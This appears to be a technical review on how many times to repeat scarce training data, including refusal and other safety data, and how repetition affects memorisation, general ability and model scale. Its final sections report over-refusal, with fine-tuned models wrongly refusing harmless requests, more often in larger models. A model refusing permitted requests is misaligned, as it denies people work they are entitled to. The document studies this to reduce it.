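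The other experiment, in Wang and Kanamori's *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), gave 100 million target tokens a fixed weight of 80%. An adapted version of the penalty mispredicted loss at new repetition counts by more than 0.2 nats. It was much better for choosing a count, and the counts it gave for medical articles and court decisions led to losses within 0.01 nats of the best measured. The penalty therefore seems to give roughly the right repetition count even when it is wrong about how sharply loss rises on either side of that count.

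Baek and colleagues model overfitting differently, as the sum of a falling training loss and a growing gap between training and test loss. Using runs with weights up to 5%, they correctly forecast that a weight of 10% would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. In their mixtures, the gap grew more slowly than the number of passes, while the penalty for repeating a single corpus grew faster. The gap and the penalty aren't identical measures, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if fresh text protects against overfitting.

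Repeating a dataset beyond the best number of passes can raise loss substantially. In another of Wang and Kanamori's experiments, a 520-million-parameter model trained on formal mathematics and code had a loss about 0.5 nats higher with 16 passes than with 8, even though it trained for twice as long. An increase of 0.5 nats means the model gives each correct token about 40% less probability on average. The result held in all twelve pairs of runs. Only a fifth of the mixture was fresh text, so loss may rise more slowly with extra passes when a safety dataset is a small share of the mixture.

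### Best counts for different kinds of text

Li and colleagues repeated four kinds of text up to seven times, one kind per run, and filled the rest of each mixture with fresh web text. The unique target data amounted to 2.5%, 5% or 10% of all training tokens. The best number of passes was 5 or 6 for mathematics, 4 or 5 for code, and 3 or 4 for Wikipedia and medical text, and it barely changed with the amount of unique data.

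| Target text | Share of fresh generic text | Best repetition count | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, 50 million tokens | 90–98% | up to about 20 | Sedova and colleagues |
| Mathematics | 40–88% | 5–6 | Li and colleagues |
| Code | 50–90% | 4–5 | Li and colleagues |
| Wikipedia, medical text | 60–93% | 3–4 | Li and colleagues |
| Formal mathematics and code, medical articles | 20% | 8 | Wang and Kanamori, largest model |
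| Court decisions | 20% | 12 | Wang and Kanamori, largest model |

The share of fresh text doesn't explain these differences by itself, since the mixtures with the least fresh text don't have the lowest counts. Training length probably matters. Wang and Kanamori lengthened training with every extra pass, and their largest model had read only about 2 tokens per parameter after 8 passes. A model trained so little gains from almost any further training. Li and colleagues fixed training at more than 100 tokens per parameter, so in their runs each extra pass replaced web text.

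Sedova and colleagues may have found higher repetition counts than Li and colleagues because their target dataset was smaller relative to the run. Their 50 million German tokens were at most 0.5% of a full run, compared with at least 2.5% for Li and colleagues. When they used two scarce sources that together equalled a tenth of the training tokens, the best count stayed below 7, though repeating a dataset that large soon leaves little room for generic text anyway. A safety corpus is usually a tiny fraction of a pretraining run, so the German result is the closer match in this respect.

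The learning rate, which sets how far each batch can move the model's parameters, also affects how many repetitions a model tolerates. Li and colleagues found that a model tolerates the most when the rate stays constant, and fewer the earlier the rate starts to fall. They suggest that a model fits repeated examples more closely when the rate is low. Sedova and colleagues kept the rate constant, so their 15 to 20 passes may be too many for the more common runs in which it falls. A falling rate can't explain the lower counts in the four-domain experiment, because its main runs also used a constant rate.

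Li and colleagues found that the lowest validation loss a model reached on the target text strongly predicted the best number of passes. The correlation was −0.944, so more predictable text tolerated more passes. They explain that repetition helps a model learn rare patterns but also makes it fit noise, the accidental details of a passage that don't help predict other passages. Predictable text has less noise to fit, so it can be repeated more before the harm outweighs the benefit. They proved that, in a simplified linear model, lower noise never reduces the best number of passes.

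The −0.944 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the variation comes from differences between only four kinds of text. Wang and Kanamori's results show the opposite pattern. Their 50-million-parameter model did best with 16 passes through formal mathematics and code, where its loss was 0.79, but with 32 passes through the less predictable Wikipedia text, where its loss was 2.91. Predictability may matter among otherwise similar datasets without being a general guide.

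How well the old four-pass rule holds also depends on the domain. Li and colleagues kept the total number of target tokens fixed and compared repeated text with the same amount of unique text. For mathematics, four passes through a quarter of the data were almost as good as one pass through all of it. For Wikipedia, two passes were slightly worse than unique text, and more than two were much worse. Encyclopedia articles contain many separate facts, so a model can learn things from a new article that it can't learn by repeating an old one.

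### Fresh web text protected scientific papers but not code

Jha and colleagues found that adding generic data does not always reduce the damage from repetition. They mixed web text that never repeated with either scientific papers or computer code, which they repeated up to 32 times. The repeated source made up 10%, 50% or 100% of the training tokens. Repeating scientific papers did much less damage when web text filled most of the mixture. For code, the damage followed the same pattern at all three shares.

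They suggest that generic data protects repeated data when the two are similar, since a scientific paper has more in common with a web page than a program does. The design allows another explanation, because they kept the number of target tokens fixed, so every doubling of the repetition count halved the amount of unique text. Web pages can teach some of what the missing papers would have taught, but they contain little that could replace missing code. On this reading, web text helps mainly by making up for the missing papers, rather than by preventing memorisation of the repeated ones.

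Similarity to the generic text doesn't explain all of the other evidence. Symbolic music looks very little like web text, yet Baek and colleagues could train their models on it for about 33 passes. Li and colleagues found that code tolerated slightly more passes than Wikipedia. Dataset size could be part of the reason. When Jha and colleagues repeated code 32 times at a weight of 10%, their smallest models trained on only 5 million unique tokens of it, whereas the music dataset had 300 million. Generic text may limit the harm from repeating a large dataset whatever that dataset contains, but may do so for a small one only if it resembles the generic text. Testing this would require varying similarity while keeping dataset size and repetition count fixed.

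### Repeating predictable safety text

Both patterns suggest that refusals may tolerate repetition well. A refusal is usually ordinary English prose, closer to a scientific paper than to code, and much of its wording is easy to predict. If the link between low loss and high tolerance holds, refusals should tolerate more passes than Wikipedia or medical text. Twenty passes through the 50-million-token safety corpus from the earlier example would require a weight of only 0.02% in pretraining, or 2% in midtraining.

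But average loss could be misleading for this kind of data. Once a refusal has begun with "I'm unable to", the model can easily predict the next several words, which lowers the average. The first few tokens determine whether the model refuses, and they depend on the request. A model could overfit on those tokens by memorising which training requests were harmful, while its average loss on new refusals stayed low because it still predicted the stock phrases well.

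Other safety data probably tolerates less repetition than refusals do. Stories and articles about well-behaved AI are varied prose, so there is no particular reason to expect the low loss that goes with high repetition counts. Rare-domain facts resemble Wikipedia, where new text was worth much more than a third or fourth pass. They are also the data most likely to need a minimum share of the mixture, and a small set could overfit before repetition alone brought it to that share.

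Fine-tuning offers less protection against overfitting than pretraining, because the ordinary instructions in the mixture often repeat along with the safety examples. When they do, the closest result is from Baek and colleagues' fine-tuning stage, where a model trained on specialised text with no fresh data mixed in began to overfit after about 5 passes.

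## How repeated data damages general ability

Repeating a small dataset too often can also make a model worse at predicting everything else. Estimates of the best number of passes can miss this harm because they mostly come from validation loss on the same kind of text that was repeated. When repeated text makes up a tenth of training, general loss suffers most at an intermediate number of repetitions, roughly 100 to 1,400 in the models tested. All of these experiments repeated ordinary text, not safety data.

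### The 2022 repeated-data study

For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main runs, 90% of the tokens appeared once, and the other 10% came from repeating a small random subset of the same corpus. When that subset was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did about as well on held-out text as one with 400 million. Hernandez and colleagues point out that leaving out that 10% of tokens would have hurt performance much less.

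Repetition did the most damage at intermediate levels. A large subset repeated a few times did little harm, and so did a tiny subset repeated a great many times. Hernandez and colleagues link this to double descent, a pattern in which test loss falls, rises and then falls again. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, they saw the whole pattern within a single training run. At 50%, test loss had a long plateau instead of a rise.

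The damage was worst when training loss on the repeated subset approached zero, meaning the model had nearly memorised it. Developers can easily watch for this by tracking training loss on the safety data separately and checking whether it is heading for zero.

Some rough arithmetic shows why training would favour memorisation at the expense of everything else. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, a 400-million-parameter model has about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has a loss of 0. Suppose memorising the repeated tenth uses up half of the larger model's capacity. Its average training loss is then

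0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly better than 2.0, even though the model has become much worse on nine tenths of its data.

### Damage to copying

Average loss understates the harm to some abilities. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row and measuring their loss. Some models copied as badly as models a third of their size when 3% of their training data was repeated at the most harmful repetition count. On ordinary test text, the same share of repeated data did no more damage than making the model 1.15 times smaller.

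Language models seem to copy using induction heads, which are circuits of two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text). An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. At the 3% share, a score for the first step, finding the earlier occurrence, fell on average as much as if the models had lost 32% of their parameters. Even one-layer models, which copy in a simpler way, got worse. After reading "Pot" in each of the last three appearances of "Potters" in the paragraph, a normal one-layer model gave the correct ending more than 97% probability, while the model trained on repeated data gave it less than 4%.

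A model can copy text it has never seen before, so losing this ability suggests that memorisation displaces general skills and not just other memorised facts. The evidence for how this happens is weaker, because copying and induction heads deteriorated together and Hernandez and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what had disrupted the heads.

Fine-tuning doesn't fully repair the damage, at least in extreme cases. In one experiment, a model was pretrained on 90% repeated data at the most damaging repetition count, then fine-tuned on Python code. It soon forgot the repeated text but still did worse on Python than a model trained on Python from scratch.

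### The peak at an intermediate repetition count

Hernandez and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, so their small models had far more data per parameter than their large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues scaled the amount of data with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages. Their standard was 20 tokens per parameter, and other runs used 5 to 80.

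Repeated documents always made up 10% of the training tokens, and the experiments varied only how many documents were repeated and how often. For example, a model could train on 1% of the corpus 10 times or on 0.01% of it 1,000 times. Some documents were repeated as many as 20,000 times. The test documents never appeared in training.

Across 25 combinations of model size and training length, loss was generally highest at an intermediate number of repetitions. In each combination, the worst run had a loss 1.0% to 4.2% above the run without repetition, with a median of 3.1%. Loss was usually lower at extreme repetition, but it fell only part of the way back to the level without repetition, and in some combinations it barely fell.

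The 34-million-parameter model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens, and the 344-million-parameter model with about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. The most harmful number of repeats was therefore lower for larger models, and it hardly changed with longer training.

### Compute-equivalent loss

A 3% rise in loss is hard to interpret, because loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training. Chudnovsky and colleagues convert it into wasted compute. They first fit a curve to the runs without repetition, where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

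L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ), with E = 2.365, K = 664,700 and γ = 0.317

E is again the irreducible loss. For a run with repeated data that ended at loss L, they then calculate how much compute a run without repetition would have needed to reach the same loss:

C*(L) = (K / (L − E))^(1/γ)

compute-equivalent loss = 1 − C*(L) / C_actual

A compute-equivalent loss of 0 means that repetition did no harm relative to the curve. For the 344-million-parameter model, the curve gives a loss of about 2.93 without repetition, which is 0.56 above E. The worst run with repetition ended about 0.65 above E. Its total loss was only 3% higher, but the part above E, which training can reduce, was about 15% higher. Because that part shrinks slowly as compute increases, a run without repetition could have matched the worst run with about two thirds of the compute, which gives a compute-equivalent loss of 0.33.

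Repetition wasted a third of the compute, although only a tenth of it went to repeated tokens. In the worst cases for the smaller models, repetition wasted 19% to 26%.

These percentages are less certain than the peak. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted the curve's three constants to only six runs, and a 1% error in the distance above E changes the estimated compute by about 3%. They also trained each configuration only once. But the peak appeared across model sizes and training lengths, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

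### Why moderate repetition does the most harm

Repeated data does the most harm when a set of intermediate size is repeated a moderate number of times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that such a set is too small to teach general patterns but takes up a large part of the model's capacity when memorised, though they did not measure how much capacity memorisation used. By this explanation, a tiny set repeated thousands of times does less harm because memorising it takes little capacity, as does a large set repeated a few times, which is too big to memorise easily and varied enough to keep teaching the model general patterns.

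Chudnovsky and colleagues show that a similar peak can occur without a neural network. In their linear-regression model, a learner predicts a number from *m* visible features, but the number also depends on hidden features. Over many independent examples, the effects of the hidden features mostly cancel out. Copies of one example share the same hidden features, so those effects add up, and the learner wrongly attributes them to the visible features.

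Suppose the training set contains *n* unique examples plus *d* others, each repeated *r* times. The expected test error is

σ² × [1 + tr(B⁻¹ (C_u + r²C_d) B⁻¹)], where B = C_u + rC_d

Here σ² is the variance from the hidden features, C_u and C_d are matrices built from the visible features of the unique and repeated examples, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the learner had *r* independent examples in place of each set of *r* copies, the r² would be r, so duplication introduces an extra factor of *r*.

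The formula becomes easier to read if *n* is much larger than *m* and the repeated examples have little in common. With *D* = *r* × *d* for the total number of repeated rows, the extra error from heavy duplication is then approximately

σ² × D × rm / (n + rm)²

With *D* fixed, this rises until *r* = *n*/*m* and then falls. Before the peak, each extra copy increases the influence of the repeated examples' accidental features. After the peak, the learner already fits those examples almost exactly, so more copies have little effect, while the number of examples distorting its predictions keeps falling.

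Simulations by Chudnovsky and colleagues match the full formula. They show that duplication is enough to produce a peak in linear regression, but a language model is far more complicated, and its peak could have other causes as well.

### Experiments that found little damage

Jha and colleagues found much less harm when they mixed fresh web text with repeated code or scientific papers. Loss on held-out web text rose with repetition only when the repeated source filled at least half the mixture. At 10%, the share Chudnovsky and colleagues used, repetition had no clear effect on that loss.

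The most likely reason is that Jha and colleagues stopped at 32 repeats in these mixtures. Chudnovsky and colleagues' fit puts the peak at 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96) repeats, where *N* is the number of parameters. For an 80-million-parameter model like those in the mixture experiment, that is about 600 repeats, nearly 20 times the experiment's maximum. When Jha and colleagues repeated the whole corpus up to 1,024 times in separate runs, validation loss did rise and then fall again.

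The experiments also repeated different kinds of text. Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated pages from the same corpus as their test set, whereas Jha and colleagues repeated code or papers and tested on web pages. Memorising code may interfere less with predicting web text than memorising other web text does. If so, repeated refusals, which are laid out as dialogues, might do less harm than repeated stories about well-behaved AI, though neither experiment tested this.

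Wei and colleagues inserted some texts 256 times into the Hubble models' training data and found no drop in general ability. But the insertions made up only 0.08% of the 100 billion training tokens, and the benchmarks they used may not detect a small rise in loss.

| Experiment | Repeated text | Share of training tokens | Most repeats | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | Random subset of the corpus | 3–90% | over 10,000 | At a 10% share, worst near 100 repeats for 800 million parameters |
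| Chudnovsky and colleagues | Random educational web pages | 10% | 20,000 | Worst at about 155 to 1,400 repeats, depending on model size |
| Jha and colleagues | Code or scientific papers | 10%, 50% | 32 | Web loss rose only at the 50% share |
| Wei and colleagues | Biographies, book passages, test questions and other texts | 0.08% | 256 | None found |

### What a 1% safety share might do

A developer is more likely to give safety data 1% of the mixture than 10%, but there is no good measurement of the peak at 1%. Hernandez and colleagues ran models with 1% repeated data but left the results out of their fits because of noise. The estimates below extrapolate from larger shares and are untested.

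The 344-million-parameter model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so a 1% share is 69 million tokens. How many times the safety text repeats within that share depends on how much unique text the developer has.

| Unique safety tokens | Repeats at a 1% share | Repeats at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1.4 | 14 |
| 5 million | 14 | 140 |
| 500,000 | 140 | 1,400 |
| 50,000 | 1,400 | 14,000 |

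At a 10% share, the worst case was 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. If the number of repeats determines where the peak falls, the worst case at a 1% share would still be about 155 repeats, but of only 440,000 tokens, or perhaps a few thousand short refusals. If the size of the repeated set determines it, the worst case would be about 15 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. The regression model supports the first possibility, since the number of repeated rows does not affect where its peak falls. The second would be a bigger problem for developers, because Sedova and colleagues found that 15 to 20 passes were best for the target text itself.

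In the earlier 50-million-token example, a 1% weight means 10 repeats in midtraining and 1,000 in a 5-trillion-token pretraining run. Real models trained at that scale are much larger than 344 million parameters, so the damage could peak at a very different number of repeats.

Repeated data should do much less damage when it makes up 1% of the training data than when it makes up 10%. We can estimate the difference with the arithmetic that Hernandez and colleagues use. Perfectly memorising 1% of the data lowers average training loss by at most 1%, so memorisation no longer lowers average loss once loss on the rest rises by about 1%. At a 10% share, that limit is 11%, and the actual rises were around 3%. If the rise at 1% is the same fraction of its limit, loss would go up by about 0.3%, which would waste roughly 5% of the 344-million-parameter model's compute.

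Even that may be too high, because damage fell faster than the share of repeated data in the 2022 experiments. In the worst case, repetition roughly halved the model's effective size at a 10% share but reduced it by a factor of only 1.15 at 3%. Copying may be an exception, because it was still badly damaged at 3%. A developer who repeats a small safety set many times should test copying directly, since average loss might barely change even if copying gets much worse.

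### Verbatim memorisation grows with duplication

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how often models reproduce their training text word for word. They count a passage as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when given the *k* tokens that came before it in training and always choosing the most likely next token. They tested 50-token passages that appeared between 2 and about 900 times in the training data of the GPT-Neo models.

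Each time the number of copies doubled, the share of passages that could be extracted rose by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models rarely reproduced text that appeared only a few times. Longer prompts revealed more memorisation. On a sample weighted towards duplicated text, the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of passages when prompted with 50 tokens, and 65% with 450.

Text that appears hundreds of times on the web may also be unusually easy to predict, which makes it hard to tell how much duplication itself contributes. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random how many copies of each text to insert. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to detectably lower the 8-billion-parameter model's loss on it, but exact reproduction became noticeable only at 16 copies.

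Models also forget some of what they memorise. Tirumala and colleagues trained a model on a batch of new text, then resumed training on the ordinary data and tracked how much of the batch it retained. Memorisation fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Training on the batch several times before resuming raised that final level by around one percentage point, while spreading the repeats out over training made almost no difference.

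More recent work shows that measuring memorisation by exact reproduction can overstate it. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers found 1,000 passages that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could complete exactly, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained the model again. The retrained model could still complete a significant fraction of them. Many of the passages that OLMo 2 could complete were software licences, which closely resemble one another. *Position* (2026) notes that when a model seems to have memorised text after one exposure, it has often just reconstructed a template. A model that produces a standard refusal word for word may therefore not have memorised any particular training example.

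Developers can also suppress exact reproduction without removing the repeats. *Apertus* (2025) trained 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns an unbroken passage. Neither model reproduced book passages it had seen up to 128 times any better than passages it had never seen. This addresses copyright and privacy, but it doesn't show whether the models learned anything useful from the repeats.

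### When memorisation replaces the rule

Memorising the wording of training examples does no harm if the model also learns which new requests to refuse, but it can memorise the wording instead of learning this.

Wei and colleagues observed something similar with benchmark questions. Their models began to memorise answers after seeing a single copy, but with small exceptions they did not improve on unseen questions from the same benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers, the models did worse on the twin of a memorised sentence than on sentences unrelated to any they had memorised. Similarly, a model that had memorised a refusal to explain how to blow up a house could wrongly refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer would normally train on many more refusals, along with paired harmless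 requests.

The number of passes probably matters as well. *FictionalQA* (2025) fine-tuned a model on invented documents mixed with web text. Loss on unseen documents of the same kind fell at first and then rose, while the model learned to reproduce its training documents exactly. Early passes can therefore teach something general even if later ones mostly add memorisation. Once a model predicts an example almost perfectly, repeating that example barely changes the parameters because its loss is close to zero, so the repetition can't correct a bad rule the model has learned.

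A model can reach a low training loss without learning the rule. To check whether it has learned the rule, a developer can compare its answers to the training requests with its answers to reworded versions and to harmless requests that resemble them.

Rare-domain facts, such as dangerous drug combinations, follow no general rule that a model could learn, so it has to recall each one, even when a user asks in unfamiliar words. Wei and colleagues found that, at high repetition counts, an 8-billion-parameter model was better at recalling details from a person's name alone if it had trained on many paraphrases of the person's biography rather than exact copies. But paraphrasing didn't help with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, where a model trained on reworded questions still couldn't answer the originals.

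## Whether larger models tolerate more or less upweighting

Larger models seem to need a smaller share of safety data, but this doesn't mean developers can repeat the data more often. As models grow, the best number of passes over a scarce dataset stays about the same or rises slightly if training length grows in proportion to model size, but falls if training length stays fixed. Most of this evidence comes from models with under a billion parameters, trained on ordinary text. In the widest comparison using refusals, which covers models of up to 70 billion parameters, the larger models usually refused more harmless requests after training on the same examples.

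### Equal training length or equal tokens per parameter

Sedova and colleagues compared five model sizes trained on the same 100 million German tokens, mixed with English. At a German weight of 20%, German loss fell and then rose in the larger models, while in the smallest models it levelled off or kept falling. After any given number of training tokens, larger models did best with fewer repetitions of the German data. They still reached a lower German loss than the smaller models before they began to overfit, so the shortage of German data was not a reason to train a smaller model.

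The fall in the best weight for 50 million German tokens, from 9.5% to 1.9%, looks like a fivefold drop in tolerance. But every model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger one read about five times as much text, and the repetition counts come out almost equal:

- 101 million parameters: 9.5% × 10.1 billion / 50 million ≈ 19 passes
- 539 million parameters: 1.9% × 53.9 billion / 50 million ≈ 20 passes

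The runs for the larger model stopped at about 20 passes, so its true best count could be higher.

Li and colleagues found that the best number of passes over the data fell towards one as models grew when the number of training tokens was fixed, but rose when the number of tokens per parameter was fixed (at more than 100). The rise was small. The correlation between model size and the best number of passes was 0.40, and the best number for each kind of text varied by only about one pass, such as from 5 to 6 for mathematics.

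They write that earlier comparisons across model sizes did not hold tokens per parameter fixed. This is true of Sedova and colleagues' side-by-side loss curves, but not of their full German runs, which agree with the newer result. Wang and Kanamori's experiments are also consistent with that result. Their best number of passes over formal mathematics and code fell from 16 at 50 million parameters to 8 at 520 million, but the small model had read about 40 tokens per parameter and the large one only about 2.

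### Why training length matters

Li and colleagues explain the difference with their simplified linear model, which learns separate units of knowledge, some common and some rare. A model of size *N* can represent only the *N* most common units. Its error has three parts:

error = units it cannot represent + units it has not fully learned + noise it has fitted

Each pass over the data reduces the second part and increases the third. If the dataset stays the same, a larger model adds only rarer units, which have few examples each. Beyond a certain size, those units contribute more noise than knowledge, so the best number of passes falls. If the dataset grows in proportion to the model, the best number of passes grows as

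*r*\* ∝ *D*^(α/β)

*D* is the number of unique examples, α sets how quickly units become rarer, and β sets how quickly they become less important. The theorem assumes β is larger than α, so the best count grows more slowly than the dataset.

In this theory, the model repeats all of its data, so *D* is the size of the repeated dataset. The target datasets in the experiments also grew with the model, because they always made up a fixed share of the training tokens. But a developer who trains a larger model on the same safety corpus is closer to the case where the best repetition count falls.

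The experiments suggest that this may not matter much in a mixture. Within each model size, a fourfold change in the amount of unique data barely changed the best count. When Sedova and colleagues made the model five times larger but kept the same 50 million German tokens, the best count did not fall. But a developer who tunes a mixture at 1 billion parameters and uses it at 100 billion is going far beyond either range.

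The scaling law from Sedova and colleagues doesn't settle the question. In its version for several model sizes, the benefit of effective data grows with model size, but the penalty on the target weight stays the same. For a fixed training length, the law therefore implies that larger models should get a larger weight, the opposite of what the experiments found. It also explained only 65% of the variation in German loss for the largest model, which they had left out of the fit, compared with 59% for a formula that ignored repetition.

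### General ability may be more fragile in larger models

Sedova and Li mainly looked for the repetition count that gives the lowest loss on the kind of text being repeated, while Chudnovsky and colleagues looked for the count that raises general loss the most. The table applies the latter's formula, 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × *N*^(−0.96), to models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with a tenth of those tokens from repeated documents. Only the first two model sizes are within the range they tested.

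| Parameters | Most harmful repetition count | Unique tokens in the repeated set | Tokens available for repeated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,360 | 50,000 | 68 million |
| 344 million | about 147 | 4.7 million | 690 million |
| 7 billion | about 8 | 1.7 billion | 14 billion |
| 70 billion | about 0.9 | 156 billion | 140 billion |

The last row is impossible because a set of 156 billion tokens can't fit into a 140-billion-token share, even if each document appears only once. The set had to outgrow the share at some model size, because the tokens available for repetition grow in proportion to the model, while the most harmful set grows almost with the square of model size.

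Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge this. For very large models, they read the law as a sign that the capacity to memorise grows faster than compute, not as an exact prediction. That reading is still slightly too strong. In their own fit, the size of the most harmful repeated set grows as compute to the power 0.93, which is faster than the number of training tokens but slower than compute. Their two fits also give different points at which the law breaks down. The formula for the repetition count falls below 1 at about 62 billion parameters, whereas the formula for the size of the repeated set reaches its limit at about 160 billion.

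The law does reasonably well slightly beyond the range of model sizes used to fit it. It gives about 66 repeats for 800 million parameters, while Hernandez and colleagues found the worst damage near 100, using a different corpus and much longer training relative to model size. The 7-billion-parameter estimate is a larger extrapolation, since that model is 20 times larger than any in the fit.

If the trend holds even roughly, the most harmful number of passes falls towards the numbers developers use as models grow. Twenty passes is far below the peak for a 34-million-parameter model but would be past it for a 7-billion-parameter one. The share of compute wasted at the peak also grew with model size, though the smaller share of safety data in most mixtures should limit the harm.

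Li and colleagues found that light repetition did little harm to general ability. They kept the share of mathematics fixed and replaced some of the unique text with repeats, up to four passes. Loss on scientific papers and news barely changed at any model size. Four passes may have been too few to reach the harmful range.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. In an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through the same large block of parameters in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model store more without much more computation per token. The active parameter count covers only the parameters used for one token, while the total count includes every expert.

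Jha and colleagues trained dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters on the same number of tokens, repeating the whole corpus. Their largest model had 1 billion active parameters and 8.5 billion in total, with 64 experts per layer and 4 in use for each token. Dense models began to get slightly worse at 8 passes, while mixture-of-experts models were already getting noticeably worse at 4. The mixture-of-experts models remained better than the dense models up to 16 passes but were worse than them by 32.

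The reversal was large. The table gives the loss for models with about 80 million active parameters, averaged over 11 held-out datasets and five training runs.

| Model | Total parameters | 1 pass | 32 passes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 82 million | 4.81 | 5.48 | 0.67 |
| Mixture of experts | 244 million | 4.46 | 6.32 | 1.86 |

Overfitting tracked total parameters rather than active ones. A dense model with 194 million parameters overfitted more than a mixture-of-experts model with 158 million total parameters and less than one with 244 million, though both mixture-of-experts models had only 80 million active parameters. A developer who wants to apply results from dense models to a mixture-of-experts model should therefore match the models by total parameters.

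Jha and colleagues suspected that the router makes overfitting worse by sending each expert the same small part of the data on every pass. Routing did settle early, and late in training the router sent more than 95% of tokens to the same top expert as at the previous checkpoint. But dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduced overfitting without making the routing less stable. They conclude that the main problem is probably what the experts learn, not the fixed routing. Removing a single expert also did more damage in models trained on repeated data, which suggests that each expert had become more specialised.

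Li and colleagues cite Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who found that sparse models benefit from more passes than dense ones. This may not contradict the rule that total parameters determine overfitting. Mixture-of-experts models are often called sparse, but so are networks with many of their connections removed, which have fewer total parameters. The finding would fit the rule if it concerns the second kind.

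### What remains of the conflict

Most of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are separated by what stayed fixed and which loss was measured.

| Experiment | Largest model | Fixed as models grew | Loss measured on | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues, equal training length | 805 million | Unique target tokens and total tokens | Target text | Lower best count |
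| Sedova and colleagues, full German runs | 539 million | Unique target tokens and tokens per parameter | Target text | About the same best count |
| Li and colleagues, equal training length | Not stated in the text | Total tokens | Target text | Lower best count |
| Li and colleagues, main runs | Not stated in the text | Tokens per parameter and unique target share | Target text | Slightly higher best count |
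| Chudnovsky and colleagues | 344 million | Tokens per parameter and repeated share | General text | Lower most harmful count |
| Jha and colleagues | 1 billion active, 8.5 billion total | Tokens per active parameter | Held-out text of many kinds | Harm begins at a lower count |

Jha and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with Li and colleagues'. Both groups scaled training with model size, yet Jha and colleagues found that larger models overfitted sooner, even among dense models. For example, training loss fell below 0.01 at 512 passes for the 80-million-parameter dense model and at 160 for the 200-million-parameter one. The pattern changed little when they trained for four times as long.

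The two teams asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. Jha and colleagues compared repeated text with the same amount of fresh text, so they measured how much worse repetition is. Li and colleagues started with a fixed amount of scarce text and tested whether another pass over it helped more than fresh web pages. Repetition could hurt a larger model more, even if extra passes over scarce text still help that model more than fresh web pages would.

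The training settings differed too. Jha and colleagues repeated all of their training data, lowered the learning rate during training and used no dropout in their main runs. Li and colleagues mixed in fresh web text, kept the learning rate constant and used some dropout. Each of Li and colleagues' choices should make repetition less harmful, but nobody has varied them one at a time across model sizes.

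### Larger models need a smaller share of safety data

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) compares many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data for fine-tuning models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller model needed a higher proportion of safety data to reach comparable safety. The larger model was also better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones, so it could more easily combine a low violation rate with a low false refusal rate. Meta used different safety mixtures for different model sizes.

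The report doesn't give the proportions in its text, and the benchmarks are internal to Meta, so outsiders can't reproduce the comparison. But in a smaller experiment, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and got very similar results with models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Those models differ less than twofold in size, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that appears between 8 billion and 70 billion.

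### The same refusals caused more false refusals in larger models

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, fine-tuned 15 pretrained models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters on the same 2,000 examples. 200 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and the rest were ordinary instructions. They tested the models on harmless requests that sound harmful, from XSTest and the harder OR-Bench. XSTest also includes truly harmful requests.

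The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family after ordinary refusal training, in which the refusals gave no written reasons.

| Family | Parameters | Violation rate, XSTest | False refusal rate, XSTest | False refusal rate, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2 → 7 billion | 10% → 2% | 26% → 29% | 32% → 36% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 → 9 billion | 17% → 4% | 11% → 15% | 29% → 36% |
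| Llama 1 | 7 → 13 billion | 1% → 0% | 31% → 34% | 52% → 74% |
| Llama 2 | 7 → 70 billion | 2% → 0% | 26% → 36% | 26% → 54% |
| Llama 3 | 8 → 70 billion | 2% → 1% | 21% → 28% | 57% → 67% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 → 70 billion | 1% → 0% | 22% → 33% | 47% → 71% |
| Falcon | 7 → 40 billion | 5% → 1% | 31% → 28% | 39% → 75% |

The larger model fulfilled fewer harmful requests in every family. It also wrongly refused more harmless ones in every family on OR-Bench, and in all but Falcon on XSTest. False refusals didn't rise at every step in size, since the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had fewer on XSTest than the 7-billion one.

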